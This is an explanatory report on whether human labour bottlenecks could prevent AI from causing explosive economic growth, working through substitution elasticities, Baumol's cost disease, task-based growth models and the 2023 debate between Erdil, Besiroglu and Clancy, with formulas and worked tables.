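# Human labour bottlenecks and the case for and against explosive growth from AI

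## What a bottleneck is and what counts as explosive growth

In the economics of artificial intelligence (AI), explosive growth means world economic output growing about ten times as fast as it does today, commonly put at 30 percent a year. Some economists think AI could cause it by doing work that people now do. Others reply that AI will do only part of that work, and that the part left to people will limit total output. A task that limits total output because nothing else can stand in for it is called a bottleneck, or weak link.

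Suppose an insurance office handles each claim in ten steps, with one clerk for each step, and each clerk can process ten claims a day. The office then buys an AI system that does nine of the steps instantly and for almost nothing. If the nine clerks who did those steps leave, each claim costs less, but the office still handles only ten a day because the tenth clerk works no faster than before. If the nine learn the tenth step instead, ten people now do it and the office handles a hundred claims a day. Economists call this movement of workers and capital to the remaining tasks reallocation, and here it raises output tenfold. After that, there are no more clerks to move, and an AI system that does the nine steps better would not raise output because those steps already take no time.

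Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described the optimistic version of this: in a job that is 90 percent automated, the remaining 10 percent could expand to fill the day, and the worker would get far more done. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the American think tank EIG, gives the example of a lawyer who spends less time on routine documents and more on the client's strategy. It also describes the alternative, in which there is less legal work to do and fewer lawyers do it. The outcome for lawyers depends largely on how much more legal work people want to buy. Across a whole economy, people who leave one trade can take up the human tasks in another, so the outcome depends on how much the rest of output relies on those tasks.

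### Tasks and how well they replace each other

Growth models describe output as the result of many different tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built on a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira in which people do a task until someone automates it, after which a machine can do it instead. The machine is a perfect substitute for a person within that task, but one task is a much worse substitute for another. For example, a machine that reads insurance claims perfectly doesn't help with visiting a flooded house.

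Economists measure how easily one good can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Trammell and Korinek (2020) explain in *Economic growth under transformative AI* that if one good becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, buyers raise their relative purchases of it by σ percent. For left and right shoes, σ is zero. It is low between food and other goods, so people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. It is high between factory goods and handmade goods, so people spent a larger share on factory goods as these became plentiful.

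The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function, in which σ stays the same whatever the quantities. For two equally important tasks, with amounts X₁ and X₂, output Y is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X_1^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}X_2^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

At σ = 1 this becomes the square root of X₁X₂, a case of the Cobb–Douglas form. Suppose we start with one unit of each task, so output is 1, then multiply the first task by 1,000 and leave the second unchanged.

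| σ | Output afterwards | Share of spending on the multiplied task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 31.6 | 50% |
| 2 | 266 | 97% |

Multiplying the first task by a million instead would raise output to 1,000 at σ = 1 and to about 250,000 at σ = 2, but at σ = 0.5 output would still be 2. Jones and Tonetti (2026) give the general rule in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, using a version of the formula without the weights. They show that when σ is below 1, output cannot exceed the amount of any one task, even if the amounts of all the others are infinite.

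Published forecasts show the same spread. *Comment on Barnett 2025* reports a 2025 estimate by Barnett that output would rise 300-fold if the remote workforce grew 1,000-fold and σ were 10. If σ were 0.5, the same AI would raise output between 1.5-fold and 3-fold. Most estimates of σ between capital and labour are below 1, although that is not quite the same quantity as σ between tasks.

Computing is the standard historical example of a bottleneck. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites the Stanford economist Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) attributes this to the fact that a computer can invert a matrix very fast, but a person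 still has to choose the matrix. This is good evidence that human labour limits the gains from machines that only invert matrices, but weaker evidence that it would limit the gains from machines that can also choose them.

### Why machines accumulate and workers do not

An economy can spend part of each year's output on machines, which help produce more the next year, and part of that output can buy still more machines. It has no similar way to turn output into workers, so it can't relieve a labour shortage by the same process.

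*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) describes a slow feedback loop that sped up growth over some 10,000 years. More output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. The demographic transition broke the loop around 1880, when people had fewer children even as output kept rising.

With the number of workers fixed, extra machines bring diminishing returns. Eventually, as Davidson puts it, every worker has their hands full with the machines already there. Suppose production is Cobb–Douglas with an exponent of one third on capital, close to capital's actual share of income. Doubling the machines then raises output by only 26 percent, while wear and tear doubles. Sooner or later all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops unless technology improves. With σ below 1, there is also a limit that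 output cannot exceed, however many machines are added.

If machines do every task, workers drop out of the formula and output becomes A times K, where K is the stock of machines. A later edition of the survey, Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), interprets A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Doubling the machines now doubles output, so there are no diminishing returns. Output grows at a rate of sA − δ, where s is the share of output that people save and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. With s at 20 percent and δ at 5 percent, growth of 30 percent needs an A of 1.75, so a machine has to produce enough to replace itself in about seven months. Full automation is therefore not quite enough for explosive growth. Machines also have to be cheap relative to what they produce, or A has to keep rising, which would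 make growth accelerate each year.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) model an economy where an AI system that does one person's work costs about $15,000. Growth exceeds 30 percent at a saving rate of about 20 percent, which is ordinary for a Western country. They base the $15,000 on an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. If the brain performs ten times that much, they consider explosive growth unlikely at 2023 hardware prices, though they expect those prices to keep falling.

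Inputs other than labour may also be fixed, especially land. In the Cobb–Douglas case with a constant population, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income going to inputs that cannot be accumulated. Today that share is mostly labour's, at about two thirds, so a 1 percent improvement in technology yields 1.5 percent growth. If machines replaced labour and only land remained fixed, with a share of 5 percent, the same improvement would yield 20 percent growth. Trammell and Korinek accept that land or energy could become a hard bottleneck if nothing substituted for it, but they think this unlikely in the foreseeable future. They point out that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it.

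Aghion and colleagues show that when σ is below 1 and people must still do even a few of the tasks, labour becomes the main limit on output and growth rates do not explode.

### Cost disease

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) described the same constraint. It divided the economy into activities where output per hour keeps rising and activities where it hardly can. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and nobody wants it performed with less. Teaching is similar, because people judge its quality partly by how few pupils each teacher has. Wages rise in both kinds of activity, because otherwise musicians and teachers would eventually leave for factory jobs. The cost of a concert therefore rises without limit relative to the cost of a factory good such as an air conditioner.

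What happens next depends on the buyers. If they cut back as the price rises, the slow activity shrinks and may vanish, as Baumol thought the great country house nearly had. If they insist on the old proportions of concerts to air conditioners, workers must move into the slow activity until almost everyone works there. In that case the growth rate of total output is

$$\frac{r}{1 + Ke^{rt}}$$

where r is productivity growth in the fast activity, t is time in years, and K is the number of workers in the slow activity for each worker in the fast one at the start. This falls towards zero, and a larger r makes it fall sooner. Say that workers begin evenly split. With r at 2 percent, growth starts at 1 percent and still runs at about 0.5 percent fifty years later. With r at 30 percent, growth starts at a spectacular 15 percent, drops to 1.4 percent after ten years and is below 0.1 percent after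 twenty. Total output doubles in both cases and then stops.

The assumption of fixed proportions is too strict. Nordhaus found in *Baumol's Diseases* that in American industry data for 1948 to 2001, stagnant sectors had rising relative prices and falling relative output, so buyers cut back. But when σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below 1, they cut back proportionally less than prices rise, so spending still shifts towards those sectors. The opposite has happened with computers, which are everywhere but make up only a few percent of the economy's value added. Jones attributes this to their rapidly falling prices.

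Coey (2025) warns against reading too much into a low growth figure that arises this way. Growth statistics weight each sector by its share of spending, so a sector whose output soars while its price collapses adds almost nothing to measured growth. A country could report almost no growth while the products of intelligence were nearly free. This is a fair point about measurement, but such a price collapse does not by itself make people very rich. In Coey's simplest example, where people want houses and computer code in equal amounts and only coding improves, they end up exactly twice as well off. A larger gain requires either that the fast-improving activity took up most of the labour at the start, like the nine steps in the insurance office, or that something new can replace the slow activity. Baumol himself gave an example of such replacement, noting that the mass media had produced close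 substitutes for live performance.

### One-time gains, bursts and singularities

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the total output of all countries. At the present rate of about 3 percent, world output doubles in 23 years. At 30 percent, it would double in less than three. Erdil and Besiroglu also use a 30 percent threshold, but they require output to exceed 130 percent of its previous annual maximum, so a quick recovery from a disaster doesn't count. As they word it, a single such year is enough. For comparison, American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, a period that included electrification, the car and the computer.

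The insurance office went from ten claims a day to a hundred and stayed there. Economists call this a level effect, a one-time rise that leaves later growth unchanged. Output grows fast during the rise, at a rate that depends on how long the rise takes. A tenfold rise in output averages about 26 percent a year if it takes 10 years, 12 percent over 20 years and 8 percent over 30. To average 30 percent a year, the rise would have to finish in under nine years.

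These are averages, and new technology seldom spreads evenly. Suppose output rises tenfold over twenty years but more than triples in the middle four. Growth in those four years would average about 33 percent, which would meet Erdil and Besiroglu's definition even though the twenty-year average is 12 percent. So a bottleneck that rules out lasting explosive growth may still allow a temporary burst of it.

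A growth effect, by contrast, is lasting. In the fully automated economy with a constant A, output grows at the new rate for as long as the model holds. If A keeps improving, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any given date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion. In their stronger Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a definite date, which is a finite-time singularity.

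A proof that a model contains a singularity tells a forecaster rather little about the next twenty years, because growth can stay slow until shortly before the singularity. Suppose technology grows at 2 percent a year and its growth rate doubles every time its level doubles. Technology then becomes infinite after exactly 50 years, but its growth rate does not pass 30 percent until year 47. Physics rules out infinite technology, as Trammell and Korinek say, but an economy might follow such a path for a while, until land, energy or something else limits it.

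### Shares of what?

Forecasters often give a single figure for how much AI will automate. That figure can be a share of tasks, of spending, of working hours, or of cognitive work only, and these shares can differ widely. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so the automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent. Yet capital's share of income levels off at around a third. People still earn about two thirds of the income while doing almost none of the tasks, because the few tasks they do are expensive.

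Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that AI could do between 90 and 99 percent of the work in jobs that make up more than a quarter of American employment, but all of the work in only about 1 percent of jobs. To convert these job counts into a share of economic activity, the modellers have to weight each job by its earnings and by the part of it that AI could do. "Remote work" is a narrower category still. In Barnett's classification, which used a language model to sort tasks, people could do about 34 percent of tasks remotely, so AI that did all of this work would still leave roughly two thirds of tasks untouched.

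Cost shares also change as automation proceeds. In the two-task example with σ at 0.5, the share of spending that went to the task nobody improved rose from half to 99.9 percent. Anyone who holds today's cost share of human work fixed in a forecast is in effect assuming that σ equals 1.

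## An economy in which some tasks can never be automated

Most later work on bottlenecks builds on the model of Aghion and colleagues, in which output requires a continuous range of equally important tasks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. One worker produces one unit of any task. Once a task can be automated, one machine can produce a unit of it instead. The number of workers is fixed, and the economy invests a constant share of its output in new machines. Firms divide the machines evenly among the automated tasks and the workers evenly among the rest.

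Write β for the automated share of tasks, K for the number of machines, L for the number of workers and A for the general level of technology. Each automated task then has K/β machines and each human task has L/(1 − β) workers, so output is

$$Y = A\left[\beta\left(\frac{K}{\beta}\right)^{\rho} + (1-\beta)\left(\frac{L}{1-\beta}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

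With σ below 1, ρ is negative, and a very large number raised to a negative power is almost zero. As machines pile up, the first term in the brackets therefore vanishes and output approaches a ceiling:

$$Y_{\max} = A\,L\left(\frac{1}{1-\beta}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

This ceiling does not depend on the number of machines. If σ is 0.5 and machines do half the tasks, the ceiling is four times what the same workers would produce without machines. An economy close to its ceiling can grow only if A rises or machines take over more tasks.

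Jones and Tonetti use a version in which machines and people each have their own productivity at each task. Near the ceiling, better machines hardly matter, and long-run growth equals the rate at which people get better at the tasks machines never take over. Jones and Tonetti assume this rate is half a percent a year, which would double output in about 140 years.

The slowest essential task could also be one that machines do. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient. Carnot's theorem limits how much of an engine's heat can become useful work, and greater intelligence cannot change that limit. A fully automated economy could still grow by building more power stations, but more slowly than the progress of computers suggests.

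When σ is below 1, automation in the model makes workers more valuable and machines less so, contrary to what one might expect. Automating another task spreads the existing machines more thinly and concentrates the existing workers on fewer tasks, so it acts like an improvement in labour. Automation raises output only if each automated task already has more machines than each human task has workers.

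### How steady automation can go with steady growth

American growth has stayed near 2 percent a year since 1870 while machines took over one kind of work after another. Zeira's original model predicts that this automation would raise growth. It sets σ at 1, which makes long-run growth equal to the rate of technological progress divided by labour's share of income, and automation lowers that share. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, growth rises from 1.5 to 3 percent as labour's share falls from two thirds to one third. Aghion and colleagues set σ below 1 partly to avoid this prediction.

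In the simulation where machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year, growth settles at a steady 2 percent. The ceiling on output rises at a rate of θ/(1 − σ), so when σ is 0.5, a θ of 1 percent is enough to give that growth. After a century, people would do 37 percent of the tasks, with 2.7 times as many workers on each, and output would be 7.4 times as high. Half of that increase, in multiplicative terms, comes from the extra workers per task (a factor of 2.7), and the rest comes from having fewer scarce tasks to limit total output (another factor of 2.7).

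This growth lasts only while automation keeps spreading to new tasks. If automation stopped permanently at 95 percent of tasks, output would rise to the limit set by the remaining 5 percent and stay there.

The model's results depend on the path automation takes. When general technology also improves by 2 percent a year, and automation proceeds just fast enough to keep capital's share of income constant, growth speeds up. When thirty years of automation alternate with thirty years of none, growth and capital's share rise and fall somewhat as they have in recent American data. Aghion and colleagues choose each path themselves and say that economists know too little to derive it. The model is therefore consistent with the steady growth of the past, but that growth is weak evidence for it.

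### What full automation changes

When machines do every task in production, the human term drops out and the ceiling goes with it. Output is again A times K, and growth accelerates if A keeps improving. A finite-time singularity requires machines to do all the research as well. In that case new technology depends on the number of machines and on existing technology:

$$\dot{A} = K A^{\varphi}$$

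Here Ȧ is the rate at which technology improves, and φ measures how much existing technology helps or hinders the search for new technology. Better technology raises output, higher output allows more machines to be built, and those machines help improve technology further. If φ is above zero, this loop is strong enough to produce a singularity. In a simplified version with A in place of K, the singularity is 1/(φg) years away, where g is the initial growth rate of technology. If g is 2 percent, the singularity is 50 years away when φ is 1, as in the earlier example, and 100 years away when φ is 0.5.

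If φ is zero or below, even full automation doesn't produce a singularity. φ could be that low if good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. AI might be better than people at absorbing everything already known, but Aghion and colleagues observe that being better at finding ideas doesn't change which ideas are left to find.

If σ is below 1, these explosions require machines to do all the tasks, but if σ = 1, humans can still do some of them. Suppose machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and φ is 0.5. A singularity then occurs if a 1 percent improvement in technology directly raises the output of goods by more than half a percent. Trammell found and fixed a mistake in the last step of the published proof of this result.

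It therefore matters a great deal whether σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 on average, and two newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They regard these as upper limits for σ between tasks, because when wages rise, firms can automate new tasks as well as use more of the tasks that machines already do, and the estimates include both responses. Computers offer some further evidence that σ is below 1. If it were above 1, their share of American business income should have risen as computing power grew rapidly, but it fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently.

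This is decent evidence that σ has been below 1 for the changes economies have gone through so far. But the ceiling depends on what happens when the quantity of some tasks becomes practically infinite, and nobody has data on that.

### The gain if displaced workers stay idle

Suppose AI makes one group of tasks infinitely productive overnight, and nothing else changes. Let s be the cost share of those tasks, which is their share of total spending before the change. (In the previous section, s was the saving rate.) In the constant-elasticity formula, Y^ρ is a sum with one term for each group of tasks, and each group's fraction of that sum equals its cost share. So before the change, the first group contributes sY^ρ and the other tasks contribute (1 − s)Y^ρ.

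When the quantity of the first group becomes infinite, its term falls to zero. The other term stays as it was, because those tasks have the same workers and machines as before. New output therefore satisfies

$$Y_{\text{new}}^{\rho} = (1-s)\,Y^{\rho}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Jones and Tonetti apply this first to software, which makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. Infinite software would raise output by 0.9 percent if σ is 0.3, by 2 percent if it is 0.5 and by 6 percent if it is 0.75. Jones told Stanford alumni in May 2026 that infinite software would make the country just 2 percent richer, the figure for σ = 0.5.

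These figures are small partly because s covers only what software does today. An AI that could write unlimited software would presumably use some of it to take over work in other industries, which would raise s.

Their second example is all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. About two thirds of income goes to labour, and they suppose half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. With σ at 0.3, making all cognitive work infinitely productive raises output by 19 percent (their draft rounds this down to 18). With σ at 0.5 the gain is 50 percent, and at 0.75 output is 3.4 times as high.

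### The gain if they move to other work

A gain of 19 percent from unlimited thinking sounds implausibly low, partly because the calculation leaves everyone who used to do cognitive work idle, like the nine clerks who left the insurance office. Jones and Tonetti do not calculate what happens when these people take up the remaining tasks, so the calculation below is new to this report.

Take an economy that uses only labour, where every worker is equally good at every task and earns the same wage. A group of tasks with a cost share of s then employs a share s of the workers. When AI takes over those tasks, the workers spread out over the rest in proportion to the people already there. The workforce in the remaining tasks grows from 1 − s of the total to all of it, so the output of each remaining task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Total output rises by that factor on top of the earlier gain:

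$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y} = \frac{1}{1-s}\times\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

This expression also appears in the ceiling at the start of the section, with β in place of s. With σ at 0.3, automating one third of the work now raises output by 78 percent instead of 19. The formula also gives the tenfold rise for the insurance office with retrained clerks, where σ is zero and s is 90 percent.

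Real economies also have machines, which changes the figures somewhat. Suppose that each task uses either workers or machines, and that cognitive work accounts for half of labour's two-thirds share of income, as in Jones and Tonetti's example. Automating cognitive work frees half the workforce to move to the other human tasks, which doubles the number of people doing them. With σ at 0.3, output rises by 48 percent if the stock of older machines stays the same, and by 169 percent once that stock has grown in proportion to output. The 78 percent gain in the labour-only economy lies between the two.

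The same two formulas give the share of work that AI must take over to raise output tenfold:

| σ | If displaced workers stay idle | If they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | 90% |
| 0.3 | 99.5% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 68% |
| 0.75 | 54% | 44% |

A tenfold rise over nine years or less averages at least about 30 percent a year, so these are roughly the shares that could support a short period of explosive growth. If workers move to the tasks that remain, automating 90 percent of the work is always enough for a tenfold rise, however poorly the tasks substitute for one another.

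Jones writes that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of the weak links. Both columns fit that description when σ is 0.3, but they differ widely in how much work people can keep. In one column, a tenfold rise is impossible if people keep more than half a percent of the work, while in the other they can keep a fifth.

Neither column describes a real transition exactly. Workers take time to move between jobs, and displaced workers in a model of the years to 2030 by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) search for work in other occupations. Some will also be worse at the new work than the people already doing it. The left-hand column is a better guide to a sudden change, and the right-hand column is a better guide to one that takes decades. Fast growth would require the tenfold rise within nine years, so it is harder to achieve than the right-hand column suggests.

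### A cap on growth and a large rise before it

In the very long run, any set of tasks that only humans can do will prevent explosive growth, however small the set is, provided that it is permanent and σ is below 1. Output eventually gets close to its ceiling, and after that it grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks.

Over the next few decades, the share of tasks that cannot be automated matters. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which 5 percent of tasks can never be automated. They calculate that infinite automation of the other 95 percent would raise output by a factor of 20 to the power σ/(1 − σ), which is 3.6 when σ is 0.3. This again assumes that workers stay in their original tasks. If they move to the tasks that cannot be automated, the gain is 72-fold. The table shows this case and two others, all with σ at 0.3. The share of tasks that cannot be automated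 is measured by their share of costs before automation.

| Work that stays human | Rise in output, displaced workers idle | Rise in output, workers move | Years of 30 percent growth that the larger rise allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7-fold | 27-fold | 13 |
| 5% | 3.6-fold | 72-fold | 16 |
| 1% | 7.2-fold | 720-fold | 25 |

An economy with a permanent bottleneck could still grow explosively for a decade or two. The bottleneck imposes a ceiling, but how fast the economy approaches it depends on the speed of automation and investment.

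The claim that growth is capped if some tasks can never be automated also assumes that every task is essential. This is true in the constant-elasticity formula with σ below 1, so a shortage of opera singers limits output in the same way as a shortage of food. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) drops this assumption and divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for output to grow without limit, or else its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed in quantity while everything else grows, and its price stays bounded.

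Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks include food, shelter, energy, logistics and science, while the examples of supplementary work include arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics. In the model, output grows as fast as the supply of computing power even if people always do some of the supplementary work by themselves. Tasks that are never automated therefore cap growth only if at least one of them is a bottleneck.

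Restrepo accepts that deciding which tasks are supplementary is a matter of judgement. Judicial work is on the supplementary list, although it could be essential to a company that needs a contract enforced. Still, it is hard to believe that every human task is as essential as the formula implies, and this weakens the case for a permanent cap.

### Why a task might stay human

Physical difficulty is the most familiar reason a task might never be automated. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. They also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy tend to be hard for machines. Millions of years of evolution refined human walking, vision and dexterity, but did not select for skill at chess.

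Self-driving cars show how slow this kind of automation can be. By Jones's count, more than twenty years have passed since DARPA, an American defence research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles, and people still do most of the driving. But this delay is poor evidence that a task can never be automated, because cars now drive themselves in some cities. Restrepo simply assumes that computers with enough energy and computing power can control whatever machinery a physical task needs.

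People may also prefer to have humans do some tasks. Jones suggests that they may value human artists, musicians and athletes. Restrepo replies by asking whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist if an AI therapist worked as well as the best human ones, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. Restrepo also asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch.

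This reply works for services that people buy for the result, but not for sport, which people watch because humans are playing. Chess programs have beaten every grandmaster for years, yet the public still follows the grandmasters. Such tasks are the most likely to stay human, but they are also among the least likely to hold back the rest of the economy, because a fixed supply of football matches does not stop machines from building more houses.

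Law is the third reason. A government can require a licensed doctor to sign a prescription or a human judge to pass sentence, however good the machines are. Such a rule may require very little human work if the doctor only signs what a machine has written, but it can cause serious delay if the doctor has to check everything, or if a new factory has to wait for an official's permit. Conversable Economist lists slow organisational and political change among the possible limits on growth even if AI improves quickly. Governments can repeal these rules, though, and a country that keeps them loses more by doing so as the rest of its economy speeds up.

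### The pressure of rising wages

Workers become expensive when their tasks are a bottleneck. In the labour-only economy, automated tasks cost nothing, so all income goes to the workers in the remaining tasks. If those tasks are the last 5 percent and σ is 0.3, wages and output both rise 72-fold. A robot that could rewire a house for fifty times what an electrician charges today would find no buyers now, but in that economy it would be cheaper than the electrician.

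In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms give a task to machines as soon as machines can do it more cheaply than people. If machines have any ability at a task, a large enough rise in wages will make them cheaper than people. The 5 percent of tasks that stay human forever must therefore be tasks that no machine could do at any price, which is a much stronger condition than being difficult or expensive to automate. Jones and Tonetti say only that people seem likely to do the work in their examples for at least several decades.

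Restrepo reaches a similar result in a different way. If a finite amount of computing can replicate every kind of human work, and the supply of computing keeps growing, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. Until then, people with a scarce bottleneck skill can earn a large premium. Afterwards, their wages fall to the cost of the computing needed to do their work.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the pressure would be stronger than Jones and Tonetti allow. In their model, new ideas improve machines at every task in fixed proportions, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the most money is. Coey also objects that a machine in the model either replaces the worker at a task or doesn't help with it at all. If AI made nurses and electricians more productive in the work they kept, the capped economy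 could grow by well over half a percent a year.

High wages do less to weaken the other two reasons. Higher ticket prices may reduce the number of concerts, but they don't make a recording into a live performance. Where the law reserves a task for people, wages 72 times as high would give everyone else a reason to change the law, but would also give the protected workers a reason to defend it and the money to do so.

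In an intermediate case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Jones and Tonetti have built examples of this case in which growth becomes explosive and others in which it stays finite. So even if each task is eventually automated, growth may not become explosive, because that also depends on how fast the last tasks are automated. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible, but expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes and growth therefore to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

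## The 2023 dispute between Erdil, Besiroglu and Clancy

The speed of automation was also a central issue in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in the magazine Asterisk in June 2023. Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at Epoch AI, put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent once AI can do the vast majority of tasks people do now. Matt Clancy, an economist who writes about innovation, put it at 10 to 20 percent. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, lasting at least a decade. Clancy took this to mean about 20 percent a year in income per person. Three months later, Besiroglu and a colleague, Ege Erdil, published their review of the arguments, which sets a higher threshold of 30 percent but requires only one year of such growth.

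### Davidson's 2021 report

Erdil and Besiroglu set out to build on the report that Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy, the funder where Clancy worked at the time of the debate. Davidson started from two trends that point to different futures, the steady growth of the past 150 years and the acceleration over the past 10,000. The growth rate of world output first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. A simple curve fitted to these data reaches infinite output by 2047. Davidson did not treat the curve as a forecast, but thought that nobody should rule out another acceleration without a good theory of why growth sped up before.

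In the survey that Davidson cites, the growth experts all thought it 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. The survey included no information about the longer trend or about AI, so it is weak evidence of what they would think about an economy run by AI. Davidson listed limits to automation among the objections to explosive growth and concluded that such growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". He also considered stagnation plausible, because ideas are getting harder to find and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly.

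### Three routes to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu give three arguments for explosive growth, and the most ambitious is about increasing returns. Let d be the percentage by which output rises if workers and machines both increase by 1 percent and technology stays the same. Let r be the returns to research, the percentage by which technology improves when cumulative research effort rises by 1 percent. If AI can do people's work, including research, an economy can spend its output on more of everything. Growth then keeps accelerating if

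$$d + r > 1$$

They take r to be 0.32, from an estimate by Bloom and colleagues for the American economy. If twice as many workers and machines produce twice as much, d is 1. Doubling all inputs then raises output 2.5-fold, because the extra research also improves technology by about 25 percent. Growth would accelerate even if d were only 0.7. In the equations, this acceleration leads to a finite-time singularity. The argument holds only if AI can replace people wherever their work is essential.

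Their second argument does without better technology and relies on the AI workforce growing fast. With labour's exponent at 0.7 in a Cobb–Douglas economy, growth exceeds 30 percent if the cost c of an AI worker satisfies

$$c \le \$150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}$$

where s is the saving rate. With their estimate of $15,000 per AI worker and a saving rate of 20 percent, the condition holds with almost nothing to spare. It also ignores wear and tear. If chips and other machines lost 30 percent of their value each year, the economy would have to save 40 percent. The $15,000 leaves out robot bodies as well, and an industrial welding robot cost about $100,000. On the other hand, the price of computation was halving roughly every two and a half years, which would cut $15,000 to under $1,000 in a decade.

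In a later interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu suggested that AI workers could cost as much as $100,000 a year if people invested enough of their income. By the review's formula, people would have to save about 75 percent of their income even if the $100,000 were a one-off cost.

The last argument is the one that allows for permanent human work. It concerns a burst of output while automation spreads. Let f be the fraction of tasks that AI cannot cheaply do. If all the displaced workers and machines move to those tasks, output rises by the factor derived in the previous section:

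$$f^{(1-\rho)/\rho} = \left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

For σ, Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from a survey by Knoblach and colleagues of American estimates for capital and labour. If σ is 0.5 and a tenth of tasks stay human, output rises 100-fold. The review gives these other cases:

| Tasks that stay human | σ = 0.33 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89-fold | 36,000-fold | 64 million-fold |
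| 10% | 32-fold | 3,200-fold | 1 million-fold |
| 25% | 8-fold | 128-fold | 4,100-fold |

The figures on the right are hard to take literally because they assume that AI does an infinite amount of every automated task. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI added only nine times the present input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American workforce. They trust this argument less than the other two, partly because they have no good evidence about f.

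### How much human work would prevent it

Erdil and Besiroglu say that human work could plausibly block explosive growth if it made up 25 percent of tasks and σ were about a third, both of which they regard as unfavourable assumptions. Elsewhere in the review, they say the same figures would allow explosive growth if automation took less than a decade. Both statements can be true, because these figures give an eightfold rise in output, which takes about eight years at the review's threshold of 30 percent a year. Over ten years, growth would average 23 percent a year, which is below that threshold but above Clancy's 20 percent.

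So the share of human work that blocks explosive growth depends on how long automation takes. Their formula gives the following shares, above which growth would average less than 30 percent a year:

| σ | Automation takes 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 17% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 7% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 46% | 21% | 9% |

Besiroglu told Clancy that the bottleneck argument holds only if there are many tasks that AI can never do, "say on the order of 25% or more". That figure is about right if automation takes ten years and σ is 0.5, but 2 percent is enough if automation takes thirty years.

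Erdil and Besiroglu show that if AI takes over a constant number of tasks each year, most of the growth comes at the end. Suppose AI takes over 1 percent of today's tasks every year and σ is a third. Output grows by only 1.5 percent in the first year and by about 6 percent a year when people still do a quarter of the tasks. Annual growth first exceeds 30 percent when the human share falls from 6 percent to 5. At this pace, an economy where people permanently kept a quarter of the tasks would never get near 30 percent growth.

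### The review's odds

The review rates nine objections by how likely each is to block explosive growth. Four of them are directly about human work:

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation keeps AI out of some work or stops its development | 10–33% |
| AI takes over tasks too slowly | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable to work without human supervision | 10–33% |
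| People want other people to do some tasks | 1–10% |

They note that slow automation could prevent explosive growth, since even a 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years averages only 12 percent a year. They think the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40 years. They base this on estimates that full automation needs at most ten billion times as much training computation as AI that first noticeably affects the economy.

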